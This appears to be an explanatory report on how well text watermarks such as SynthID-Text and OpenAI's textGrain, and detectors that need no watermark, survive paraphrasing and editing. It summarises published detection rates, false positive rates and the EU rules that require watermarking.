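All three designs work only when more than one next token is plausible. If the next token is certain, a green list can't change it, every candidate in the tournament is that token, and Aaronson's method selects it whatever number it is assigned. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the examples of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a standard line of code that adds up a list of numbers. People and models would continue both in the same way, so the wording can't show whether a person or a model wrote them.

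In Aaronson's scheme, higher-entropy text carries a stronger watermark. A watermarked token that the model had given a probability of 10% adds 2.9 to the score on average, and one with a probability of 50% adds 1.5. A token with a probability of 100% adds 1, the same as a token in human writing. A list of dates from the First World War therefore carries almost no detectable watermark, while loose commentary on those dates can carry a strong one.

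In the 2023 test of the green list, low entropy explained nearly all the misses. Kirchenbauer and colleagues excluded the quarter of texts with the lowest entropy and detected the watermark in all of the remaining 375. Many of the undetectable texts were passages the model had memorised and reproduced almost word for word.

Better models can make watermarks harder to detect. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of their next word, and that training on human feedback can make them more certain still. Fernandez and colleagues had Meta's Llama models rewrite short Python programs, adding a watermark as they did so. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, they detected the watermark in none of the programs rewritten by the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. With an 8-billion-parameter model at the most random setting they tried, only 71% of the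 programs still worked, and they detected the watermark in 29% of those.

Short answers make watermarks harder to detect, even in prose. Sander and colleagues watermarked 6,000 answers in five languages and tested them without any edits. The answers averaged about 150 tokens each. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the watermark was detected in 63.3% of them.

A checker can detect a watermark more reliably by giving more weight to high-entropy tokens, those chosen where several tokens were plausible. It doesn't have the original probabilities, but it can estimate them by running a second model on the text. For a typical 400-token answer, Sander and colleagues found that the chance of an unwatermarked text scoring as high was about 1 in 60,000 without weighting. Weighting with a very small model lowered this to about 1 in 1.6 million, and weighting with the model that generated the text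 lowered it to about 1 in 160 million. Fernandez and colleagues had tried discarding the low-entropy tokens instead, which helped little.

### What one changed word does

The watermark lies in the relation between each word and the words just before it, so changing one word also damages the evidence in the unchanged words just after it.

Suppose a student's essay contains "Rigid alliances turned a regional crisis into a world war", and the student changes "turned" to "transformed". (For simplicity, treat each word as one token.) If γ = 0.25, "transformed" has a one in four chance of being on the green list. The next word, "a", is unchanged, but the checker now uses "transformed" to recreate the green list for "a", so "a" also has only a one in four chance of counting as green. With a scheme like SynthID-Text that looks back four tokens, the change also affects "regional", "crisis" and "into".

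If someone replaces tokens at random throughout a text, a scheme that looks back one token keeps evidence only where two neighbouring tokens both survive, so replacing half the tokens leaves about a quarter of the evidence. For a scheme that looks back four tokens, five consecutive tokens must survive, so replacing about 24% of the tokens is enough to leave a quarter of the evidence.

Using only the previous token makes it easier for outsiders to work out the green lists by studying which words tend to follow which. Providers therefore have to balance secrecy against resistance to editing. Sebastian Raschka explains in a short note that Anthropic's watermark for Claude also uses a key and recent tokens.

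Reordering whole sentences does much less damage than rewording them, since it breaks the sequence of words only where sentences join. This is why Aaronson expected his watermark to survive reordered sentences or a few insertions and deletions.

### What length buys back

In the worked example, the original 200 tokens contained 100 green ones, 50 more than chance predicts. If rewording leaves a quarter of that excess, the checker will find about 62 or 63 green tokens, and z will fall from 8.2 to 2.0, well below the threshold of 4. Even if the threshold were lowered to allow a 1% false positive rate, the checker would catch only about four in ten such texts.

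Now suppose the text has 800 tokens and rewording has diluted the watermark just as much. The excess is four times as large, at 50 tokens, but the standard deviation has only doubled, to about 12.2. So z is 4.1, just above the threshold. A longer text partly offsets the effect of rewording because the excess grows faster with length than the standard deviation does.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give a formula for the length a checker needs. For the example above, it works out as follows:

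| Share of the excess that survives | Tokens needed for an average z of 4 |
|---|---|
| All | 48 |
| Half | 192 |
| A quarter | 768 |
| A tenth | 4,800 |

If half as much of the excess survives, the checker needs four times as much text. A 600-word essay, roughly 800 tokens, is just long enough if a quarter of the excess survives but far too short if only a tenth does.

An average z of 4 also isn't enough for reliable detection, because individual texts vary around the average and the checker would miss about half of them. To catch 95% of texts that keep a quarter of their excess, each text would have to be about 1,600 tokens long, twice the length of the essay.

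### Tests with human and machine paraphrasers

The reliability study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tested how much evidence of a watermark survives when people try to remove it. The study is dated because it used models from 2023, but its design was good. Fourteen graduate students with writing experience rewrote watermarked answers to everyday questions. They knew the text was watermarked but didn't have the key, and they had to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and length. The best performers could win a $100 gift certificate.

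Detecting the watermark after this strong human paraphrasing took about 800 tokens of text on average, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues explain that people who reword a text still reuse names, long words and stock phrases from the original. A long word often consists of several tokens, so it can carry some of the watermark by itself.

The 800-token figure, though, is an average from a small sample of fourteen writers, who differed in how much of the watermark they left. As the worked example shows, a checker can miss many individual texts at the length where the average crosses the threshold.

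The same study had two language models paraphrase complete texts and measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random watermarked text higher than a random unwatermarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before paraphrasing, the AUC was above 0.999. Paraphrasing reduced it by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of about 200 tokens, but it stayed above 0.9 when the original had 600 tokens. The students removed more of the watermark than either model did.

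A detector with an AUC of 0.9 may still catch few texts at a false positive rate of 1%, because AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that flag a large share of human texts. Today's language models may also paraphrase more thoroughly than those of 2023. Aaronson was already more pessimistic in 2022, when he said that OpenAI's prototype would not be able to detect text that another AI had paraphrased.

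The reliability study supports the expectation that a watermark would weaken more gradually than a virus signature. It also finds that a weakened watermark can become detectable again in a longer text. The study does not settle whether enough of the watermark remains in an essay of ordinary length to identify the source reliably.

### When a few edits are enough

Under less favourable conditions, light editing can make a watermark much harder to detect. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) tested Aaronson's scheme on 400-token texts with a false positive rate of 1%. They detected 87.8% of the unedited texts. This fell to 64.7% when they replaced a random 5% of the tokens with synonyms, and to 30.2% in the worst case, when they changed the 5% of tokens that carried the strongest evidence of the watermark.

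Only someone with the key could pick out those tokens, so 30.2% is a lower limit for 20 changed tokens, and an ordinary editor would not achieve it. The edits were also simulated, despite the paper's title. A person who changes 20 words in an essay will usually choose words that sound wrong, and those may or may not carry much of the watermark.

These results look much worse than those of the reliability study, where people rewrote everything. The main reason is probably low entropy. Li and colleagues used OPT-1.3B, the small model from the 2023 test, at a setting where it nearly always picks the most probable word. The texts contained little evidence of the watermark to begin with, and many were only just above the detection threshold, so a small loss was enough to push them below it.

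Li and colleagues also argue that the usual detection method, which adds up the scores of all tokens, makes the watermark even harder to detect after editing. Adding up the scores works well if every token carries some evidence, but in an edited text many tokens contribute only noise, which can hide the evidence in the rest.

Their alternative, Tr-GoF, tests how the scores are distributed. It converts each token's score into a p-value, the chance of seeing a score at least that high in human writing. In a human text, these p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. In an edited watermarked text, most of them may still look like this, but there will be too many small ones. Tr-GoF finds the point where the p-values depart most from an even spread, ignoring the most extreme values because they are unstable. It adapts to the text, so users don't have to specify how much was edited or how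 predictable the model's token choices were.

Li and colleagues prove that this helps most when the model had few likely tokens to choose from. In their analysis, as the number of tokens n in the text grows, the share that still carry evidence shrinks like n^(−p) and the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks like n^(−q). Every method eventually fails if q + 2p is greater than 1, and Tr-GoF works whenever q + 2p is less than 1. Methods that add up scores already fail once q + p exceeds 1/2.

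With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, for instance, Tr-GoF succeeds as the text grows without limit, but adding up scores does not. At 10,000 tokens, these values would mean that about 16% of the tokens still carried evidence and that the model predicted each token with about 99% confidence. The proof covers only the limit, so it doesn't guarantee success at 10,000 tokens, let alone for an 800-token essay. In the experiments, Tr-GoF was competitive with the older methods and sometimes better, with the clearest gains under worst-case edits.

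### Finding a watermarked passage in a longer document

People also paste AI-generated paragraphs into documents they wrote themselves. Even if the pasted text is unchanged, a checker that scores the whole document mixes it with a lot of human writing. The reliability study included a test that searches for the stretch of text with the highest z, and that test did best when only a tenth of a document carried the watermark.

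Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal by placing 400 watermarked tokens from Qwen 3.5-27B, a 2026 model, in unwatermarked Wikipedia text. Scoring the whole document no longer detected the watermark once the document reached about 4,000 tokens, even when a 1% false positive rate was allowed. TextSeal's search still found the passage in a 12,000-token document, where it made up 3.3% of the text, and the chance of a false alarm was below 1 in 10,000.

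Searching hundreds of passages gives a checker hundreds of chances to find a coincidental match, so it needs stronger evidence from each passage. When Sander and colleagues split the 400 tokens among three places in an 8,000-token document, TextSeal still detected them. Detection was much weaker when they split the tokens into five pieces of about 80 each.

These tests are good evidence that a watermark can survive being copied into a longer document. They are weaker evidence about rewording, because every watermarked passage was intact. Sander and colleagues say that semantic watermarks resist deliberate removal better, but left them out because they are harder to deploy.

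### Rewording that adds a watermark

Rewording can also put a watermark into a text. In post-hoc watermarking, a language model paraphrases an existing document and embeds the watermark in its word choices. People usually do this to protect copyrighted work or to find out whether someone has used it to train another model.

Fernandez and colleagues tried this on 100 passages of about 200 tokens from Charles Dickens' novels. Aaronson's scheme gave the best balance between a strong watermark and natural wording when the model drew its words in the usual way. Larger models kept closer to the original meaning but left weaker watermarks. In one example, a small model reworded Scrooge's conversation with the ghost in *A Christmas Carol*, and an unwatermarked text would have had about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring as high as the result.

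The study did not test whether anyone could remove a watermark, but it implies that an AI-generated essay loses some or all of its watermark when a second chatbot rewords it and adds its own. A teacher who found the new watermark would still not know whether the first draft came from another chatbot, the student or another writer.

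## How well do the watermarks now in commercial use hold up?

For two years after Google introduced SynthID-Text in Gemini in 2024, no other company watermarked text on a comparable scale. Anthropic and OpenAI followed in the second half of 2026, and OpenAI published some detection rates, including one for edited text. OpenAI's rates are among the few that describe a commercial product, since most earlier measurements came from research prototypes.

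### What EU law asks for

The main reason for the change is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. According to *Watermarking* (2026), the duty doesn't cover help with standard editing that leaves the user's text and its meaning substantially unchanged, or systems that the law authorises for investigating crime. Systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply.

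The law lets providers choose their method. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on June 10 to fill in the details, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Code's robustness standard extends only to what is technically feasible, so a provider whose watermark disappears after a paraphrase can argue that nobody knows how to do better.

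The Code also calls for layered marking, in which one kind of mark backs up another. OpenAI does this for images by combining C2PA metadata, which can hold more information, with a watermark that is more likely to survive a screenshot. Anthropic also attaches C2PA metadata to files Claude creates. But an essay pasted from a chat window has no metadata, so only the watermark is left.

### Why OpenAI held back its first watermark

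OpenAI had a working prototype by late 2022. The fear of losing customers that Aaronson described had some basis. The company surveyed ChatGPT users in April 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Simon Willison (2024) quotes. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't, and 69% expected cheating detection to lead to false accusations. Yet in another survey OpenAI commissioned that month, people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one.

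OpenAI gave priority to marks for images, audio and video, according to an August 2024 update to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) lists two further concerns that OpenAI raised in 2024: even a low false positive rate produces many wrongly flagged texts at ChatGPT's scale, and detection affects non-native speakers most, as they rely more on AI for help with writing.

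A law that applies to every provider removes much of the commercial objection to watermarking, because rivals have to mark their text too. It doesn't make false accusations less likely, and customers still objected. The business press reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions after Anthropic announced its watermark.

### The three systems

Google's watermark is the tournament scheme that Dathathri and colleagues described. Google DeepMind released it as open-source software in 2024 with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hugging Face, *Introducing SynthID Text*). Outside researchers usually test this open version because they don't have Google's keys or exact settings.

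Anthropic uses its own version of SynthID-Text. By early December, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models that support the watermark, some released well before the European law that requires it began to apply. The watermark is also present when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and users can't switch it off. Anthropic applies it worldwide because it doesn't "yet have a durable way to scope it by region".

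OpenAI took a narrower approach with textGrain, a watermark it announced on October 5 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026), published by the marketing news site PPC Land, reports that over the following weeks OpenAI would begin marking eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex by default, but only in the EU. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models could turn the watermark on anywhere, but it would otherwise stay off.

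textGrain combines features of the green list and Aaronson's scheme. The key sorts the vocabulary into groups and generates several sets of scores for them. For each token, the software picks one set at random and tilts the model's choice towards the groups that score highly in that set. A limit called the entropy budget restricts the tilt to a share of the freedom the model has at that position. Some ordinary randomness therefore remains, which reduces the repetition that troubles Aaronson's scheme, and on average every token keeps its original probability.

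### What OpenAI measured

At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of unedited 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of unedited 400-token passages. The detection rate was "substantially lower" in subjects that leave less choice of words, such as mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17% of passages.

The size of that drop depends on the length of the edited passages, because the detection rate before editing was about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. A normal curve gives a rough estimate of how much of the signal the edits removed. With a 1% false positive rate, a text has to score about 2.3 standard deviations above chance to be flagged. Catching 80% of passages takes an average score of about 3.2, catching 95% takes about 4.0, and catching 17% takes only about 1.4. So about 43% of the signal survived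 if the edited passages had 200 tokens, and about 35% if they had 400.

Either figure is plausible given how these watermarks work. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, a scheme that bases each token's watermark on the previous token keeps about 56% of its signal, and one that uses the previous four keeps about 24%.

A 600-word essay has about 800 tokens, which gives the detector more evidence. If the signal builds up with length as it does for a green list, the detector would catch about 66% of such essays after a quarter of the words had changed, assuming the 17% detection rate came from 200-token passages. If that rate came from 400-token passages, it would catch about 35%. Both estimates are probably too high. The same calculation predicts that detection of unedited text rises from 80% at 200 tokens to 98% at 400, but OpenAI measured about 95% at 400. A student who rewords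 every sentence is also likely to change more than a quarter of the words.

Puccetti's scale is based on how many words someone can change before detection falls below 80%. For 200-token passages, textGrain would get the lowest grade, because detection is only about 80% before anyone changes a word.

OpenAI says textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods in its own comparisons, including SynthID-Text, but it gave no figures for them. A theoretical analysis by Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, is less favourable. It uses Li and colleagues' framework, in which p describes how fast the evidence thins out as a text grows and q describes how fast the model's uncertainty shrinks. They prove that if the number of score sets is fixed, no detector can find textGrain's watermark once p + q exceeds 1/2, a stricter limit than the 2p + q = 1 that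 applies to Aaronson's scheme.

In the earlier example, where p was 0.2 and q was 0.5, the best detector would eventually find Aaronson's watermark, but no detector would find textGrain's. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace this weakness to the small number of score sets rather than to the ordinary randomness that textGrain preserves. They construct another scheme that gives up no more randomness than textGrain and is still detectable where textGrain is not. More sets can make edited text easier to detect, but only with a better test than OpenAI's, which adds up the scores of all tokens.

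This doesn't contradict OpenAI's comparison, because the proof concerns texts that grow without limit and the comparison is with Aaronson's scheme, not Google's. But it does suggest that OpenAI gave up some resistance to editing to get more varied answers.

### What editing does to SynthID-Text

Anthropic has given no detection rates for Claude's watermark. The company expects the mark to survive light editing, while a complete rewrite removes it. Most reworded essays fall between these two, and for those Anthropic says only that the mark may no longer be detectable.

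Tests of the open version of SynthID support the claim about light editing, at least for random changes. *ByteMark* (2026) tested it on text from three open-weight models, after randomly deleting 15% of the words or inserting random tokens equal to 15% of the text's length. SynthID's AUC stayed above 0.99 in every case, so marked texts still nearly always scored higher than human ones. But a provider sets its threshold on unedited text, and *ByteMark* cautions that many edited texts may fall below it even when the AUC is high.

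Paraphrasing usually breaks up the long runs of original wording that random deletions leave in place. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) found that detection accuracy "drops sharply even under light paraphrasing or translation". Google acknowledged this weakness in 2024.

A provider could make its watermark stronger, but the writing would be somewhat worse. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (Aremu, Poppi and Lukas, 2026) notes that providers currently choose one strength for every request, although they may want a robust watermark on text that people are likely to misuse and none on routine editing. Its system adjusts the watermark to each kind of request, following rules the provider writes in plain language. In tests with a green list, it detected more paraphrased text on misuse-prone requests than any single setting with the same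 writing quality and the same detection rate before paraphrasing. A provider would first have to recognise those requests, which is difficult because a student's request for an essay looks much like anyone else's.

### Whether 1% really means 1%

All these detection rates rest on the assumption that the false positive rate is what the company intended. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, using 1,000 keys per watermark on human-written and other unwatermarked material. They tested the open SynthID-Text and a version of textGrain that they rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report.

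For textGrain, the false positive rate averaged across keys was close to the intended 1%, but some keys had much higher rates. This matters because a provider uses one key for everyone. If nine keys in ten never flagged human text and the tenth flagged 10% of it, the average would be 1%, but a provider using the tenth key would wrongly flag human text ten times as often as intended.

The detector that Google probably uses for SynthID has no formula for its false positive rate, so engineers set the threshold by running it on a sample of unwatermarked text. That threshold is reliable only if the texts checked later resemble the sample. The false positive rate changed from one collection of texts to another, and on Python code it exceeded 1% with every key.

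Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold for watermarks like textGrain, whose false positive rate is right on average across keys. A provider that wants an overall rate of 1% could flag a text only if its score would occur by chance less than once in 40,000 times. The average false positive rate across all keys would then be at most 1 in 40,000, so at most 1 key in 200 could have a rate above 1 in 200. The chance of picking such a key (0.5%) plus the highest rate among the other keys (0.5%) is at most 1%. The correction doesn't work for SynthID's detector, whose error rate depends on the sample.

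The researchers found that most watermarks were detected almost as often under the stricter threshold. The drop would probably be larger for short or edited passages like OpenAI's, because their scores are already close to the ordinary threshold.

None of this shows that Google, Anthropic or OpenAI uses a bad key. They may have tested many and kept a good one, as Fernandez and colleagues did. Outsiders can't check, because only the companies hold the keys.

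### Who can use the detectors

Anyone can check an image or audio file for OpenAI's marks, but people who want to check text must apply for access, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*. OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case, and its detector shows them only whether it found a watermark, not who generated the text. Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output.

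OpenAI says it restricts access to the detector because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". A public detector would let anyone accuse a writer based on one result, and people would read a negative result as proof of human authorship. Restricted access also protects the watermark, since someone trying to remove it can't check whether an edit has worked.

Under the restriction, a school with a suspicious essay might get access to Anthropic's detector but probably not to OpenAI's. Even with access to every detector, the school would have to run the essay through each one, because each company's key detects only that company's watermark. Three independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together flag about 3% of human-written essays.

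Restricted access also makes the companies' claims hard to test. Nemecek and colleagues sort claims about commercial watermarks by what is needed to test them. Anyone can check Anthropic's statement that its watermark adds no hidden characters, and the statement is correct. Testing how well a deployed watermark survives paraphrasing requires the company's detector, preferably one that gives a score instead of a yes or no. To find out whether Claude's watermark affects the writing, researchers would need matching outputs with and without it. Nemecek and colleagues could test only SynthID-Text, which is open, and found that it affected prose no more than rerunning the model with different random numbers did.

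Even a researcher with a detector can't verify some claims. Anthropic, for example, says its watermark can't be traced to a user or organisation. But a company that gave each customer a separate key could identify the customer by checking which key matched, and outsiders would see no difference in the text. Only an audit of how the company assigns its keys could rule this out. Nemecek and colleagues therefore recommend accredited auditors and a shared test protocol, which could settle most of these questions without making the detector public.

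Tools advertised as removing Claude's watermark appeared within days of the announcement, and nobody outside Anthropic could check whether they worked.

### Text that never had a watermark

A watermark detector can't identify text from a system that doesn't add a watermark. OpenAI leaves textGrain off by default outside the EU, so most of what people write with ChatGPT there is unmarked. The student in Chicago would hand in a marked essay after using Claude but not after using ChatGPT, perhaps without knowing that watermarks exist.

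Few laws outside Europe require text watermarks. *AI's Rubberstamp*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA, notes that the United States has no federal requirement and that California's AI Transparency Act covers AI-generated images, video and audio but not text.

Regulation can't easily ensure that text from open-weight models is watermarked. SynthID-Text and textGrain work while the software is choosing each token, and people who run a model on their own computers control that software, so they can leave the watermark out. A pattern in the model's parameters is harder to leave out, but anyone who has the parameters can alter them. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* concludes that watermarks will mainly help to identify text from popular models and will be of limited use where the stakes are high.

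The gap also affects how much robustness is worth. *Look It Up* (2026), which presents a watermark for short texts, does not test heavy paraphrasing. It argues that someone who can have another model rewrite a whole text can usually have that model write a new one without a watermark. This reasoning is persuasive for social media posts, which are quick to replace, but weaker for a student who has spent an evening developing an argument with Claude and wants to keep it.

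The share of AI-generated text that carries a watermark can matter as much as how well the watermark survives rewording. If half of a class's AI-written essays come from systems that don't add watermarks, a detector that finds 80% of the watermarked essays finds only 40% of all the AI-written ones, even if nobody rewords anything.

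## Do classifiers that need no watermark survive rewording?

A classifier needs only the text, so a school can run any essay through one, whichever system wrote it. Some institutions already act on the results. In 2026, one track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened every submission with a commercial detector and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, according to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026).

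How well a classifier detects reworded text depends mostly on what it measures. Detectors that measure only word predictability tend to do badly. The best commercial detectors have caught nearly all machine-reworded text in some tests, but they can miss most of a new model's output.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

A zero-shot detector needs no labelled examples and uses only the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to a text's tokens. The average negative logarithm of these probabilities is the text's average surprise, and the exponential of that average is its perplexity. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Machine text usually has lower perplexity than human text, so the simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity is below a threshold.

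However, perplexity also depends on the subject. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various Machine-Generated Text Detection Methods*, describe what researchers call the "Capybara Problem". If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a capybara who studies astrophysics, the story will contain improbable words, and its perplexity may be as high as that of human writing.

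DetectGPT (2023) tries to correct for this by comparing a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. Another model makes the copies by replacing short stretches of text, and the detector calculates

score = log p(original) − average log p(altered copies)

where p is the probability that the language model gives the whole passage. A model's own writing tends to be more probable than small variations on it, so the score is high. A person's wording is less often the model's favourite, and small changes can raise its probability as well as lower it.

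Scoring all those copies is slow. Fast-DetectGPT avoids this by comparing the log-probability of each token in the text with the average log-probability of tokens sampled from the model at that position. It adds up the differences and divides the sum by their standard deviation.

Binoculars (2024) uses two closely related models. It divides the text's average surprise under one model by the average surprise that the other model's predictions would produce at the same positions. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes less than perplexity does. Binoculars flags a text as AI-generated if its ratio is below about 0.9. In Shportko and Verbitsky's tests, human texts had a median ratio of about 1.0.

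All three detectors still depend on likely words, which rewording can remove. In an invented example, an AI-written essay has an average surprise of 2.4, and Binoculars calculates an expected value of 3.0. The ratio is 0.80, so the detector flags the essay. If rewording raises the average surprise to 2.8 and the expected value stays the same, the ratio rises to 0.93 and the essay passes.

Early results were poor. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites an experiment by Krishna and colleagues in which machine paraphrasing reduced DetectGPT's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

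### Learning from labelled examples

Developers often build a trained detector by adding a final layer to a small language model such as RoBERTa. The language model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the added layer converts those numbers into a "human" score and a "machine" score. Developers then train the detector on texts labeled as human or machine, adjusting it until its scores match the labels.

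The detector can learn to use any feature that separates the two collections, such as vocabulary, sentence length or punctuation. This gives it more evidence than perplexity alone, but it may also learn accidental differences, such as the human examples being older or less polished.

Rewording can remove the phrases that a trained detector associates with AI-generated text. But if another language model does the rewording, it adds patterns of its own, which a detector trained on similar text may recognise. Developers can also train a detector specifically to handle rewording. RADAR, from 2023, trains a detector and a paraphrasing model against each other, so that the detector learns from rewordings it previously missed.

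OpenAI released a trained detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In the company's own evaluation, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Of the 1,000 essays in the earlier example, 100 of them AI-written, it would have flagged 26 AI essays and 81 human ones. Even without rewording, about three-quarters of the essays it flagged would have been human-written.

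RAID, a benchmark that Dugan, Hwang and colleagues published in 2024, made it easier to compare detectors under harder conditions. It contains more than six million texts from 11 models, some of them altered to mislead detectors. Its main finding was that deliberate alterations and unfamiliar models could easily mislead the detectors of the time. However, RAID paraphrased each text only once, so it didn't test the effect of repeated paraphrasing.

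### What repeated paraphrasing does

In *PADBen*, Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) tested 11 detectors on text that a language model had reworded up to three times. They started with 16,233 short human texts, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write counterparts, and then had models paraphrase both. Seven of the detectors were general chatbots asked to judge the text.

The paper's detailed results are less dramatic than its abstract, which describes detectors that exceed 90% accuracy on direct AI output and "fail catastrophically" on repeatedly paraphrased text. In comparisons of a human text with an AI text, RADAR's AUC was 0.910 for direct output and 0.909 after three rounds of paraphrasing. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC fell much more, from 0.787 to 0.606. Most of the other detectors were already close to guessing (0.5) on direct output, so they had little accuracy to lose.

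At a 1% false positive rate, RADAR caught only about 6% of AI-written single sentences, with or without paraphrasing, so it isn't a usable detector for texts this short despite its stable AUC.

Short texts may also explain why Binoculars did so badly in this benchmark, since a single sentence gives it very little to analyze. Shportko and Verbitsky measured how far its scores for human and AI text differed, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.04 with 32 tokens of context and 0.28 with 512.

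In Zha and colleagues' results, detectors failed most clearly at telling human texts from AI texts after a model had paraphrased both. RADAR's AUC for single sentences was about 0.63, and the other detectors were close to chance. We would expect this if detectors, like watermarks, identify the last model that processed the text.

Shportko and Verbitsky tested three approaches on longer texts, both separately and combined: Binoculars, a trained RoBERTa detector, and five simple measurements such as word length and variation in sentence length. They used a commercial tool to reword 201 AI-written texts, added 201 human texts, and reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flags that are correct.

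| Detector | F1 before rewording | F1 after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Trained RoBERTa | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Simple measurements | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| All three combined | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Binoculars lost the most, which fits its dependence on word probabilities. Shportko and Verbitsky conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and resilience, because the combinations that included Binoculars started highest and fell furthest. One rewording tool and 201 texts are weak evidence for that conclusion. The final scores are also hard to interpret. A detector that flagged every text in this evenly split sample would have an F1 of 0.67, so a score of 0.67 could come from a useless detector or from a fairly useful one that flags texts sparingly.

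### Commercial detectors do better

The strongest evidence that classifiers can survive rewording comes from commercial products. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), an independent University of Chicago study, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with an open RoBERTa detector built for GPT-2, a 2019 model. The study used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and matching passages written by four language models.

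On unaltered text, all three commercial products did well. With thresholds tuned to these passages, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 1% of the human texts in any genre and missed at most 2% of the AI texts from any model. The old RoBERTa detector, which is free, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human texts, depending on the genre, so free detectors can be a poor guide to how well commercial ones work.

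Jabarian and Imas then ran all the AI passages through a commercial "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to make it look human. Across the combinations of genre and model, Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages, Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

The rewritten passages didn't always keep their meaning, which weakens the test. One original article reported that a North Dakota bill on cultural training for legislators had failed in a Senate vote. A rewritten version added testimony from a seemingly invented state employee and blamed the outcome on "a recent court loss". A student would have to correct errors like these before handing in the essay, and the study didn't test how well the detectors work on corrected text.

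The study also compares the detectors under fixed limits on the false positive rate. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram missed fewer than 1% of unaltered AI passages, while GPTZero missed all of them. GPTZero gave about 0.7% of human passages the same very high scores as AI text, so it could meet that limit only by flagging nothing. With a limit of 1%, it missed at most 3% of the AI passages. A small change in the false positive rate an institution accepts can therefore determine whether a detector is usable.

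### Readers who recognise reworded text

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) compared detectors with human readers. Its five experiments each used 30 articles from American publications and 30 AI-written articles with the same titles. People who rarely used chatbots for writing did about as well as guessing, though they were confident in their answers. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles.

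One experiment used AI articles that had gone through an extra round of machine paraphrasing. Another used articles that OpenAI's o1-pro had written to pass as human-written. The table shows the share of AI articles that each detector caught.

| Detector | Unaltered GPT-4o | Paraphrased GPT-4o | o1-pro, written to pass as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five expert readers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
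| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60% | 7% |
| Binoculars, strict setting | 97% | 13% | 0% |
| RADAR | 67% | 10% | 0% |

RADAR did well in Zha and colleagues' benchmark, where it could usually rank an AI text above a human one, but here it had to decide about each article separately, and it caught 3 of 30 after paraphrasing.

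Each percentage in the table is based on only 30 AI articles. A detector that missed one article in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't show that the true rate is close to 100%. Across all five experiments, the expert panel wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, though its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 2%. Pangram wrongly flagged three.

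Relying on one expert would also be risky. One of the five caught none of the articles written to pass as human, because their informal language convinced this reader that a person had written them. The panel succeeded partly because its members noticed different things.

Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53% of the readers' explanations. They also mentioned sentence structure (36%), a lack of originality (24%) and quotations that all sounded alike (22%). Many of these features survive paraphrasing, which changes phrases within a sentence but usually leaves the article's structure, examples and quotations in place. Readers mentioned typical AI words even more often in their explanations of paraphrased articles (88%) than in those of unparaphrased GPT-4o articles (70%), perhaps because a second pass by a language model added more of these words.

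*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) suggests that readers can use more than word choice to recognize AI text. Its 19 annotators identified AI text with 87.6% average accuracy across nine languages, and the main differences between human and AI text were in concreteness, cultural nuance and diversity.

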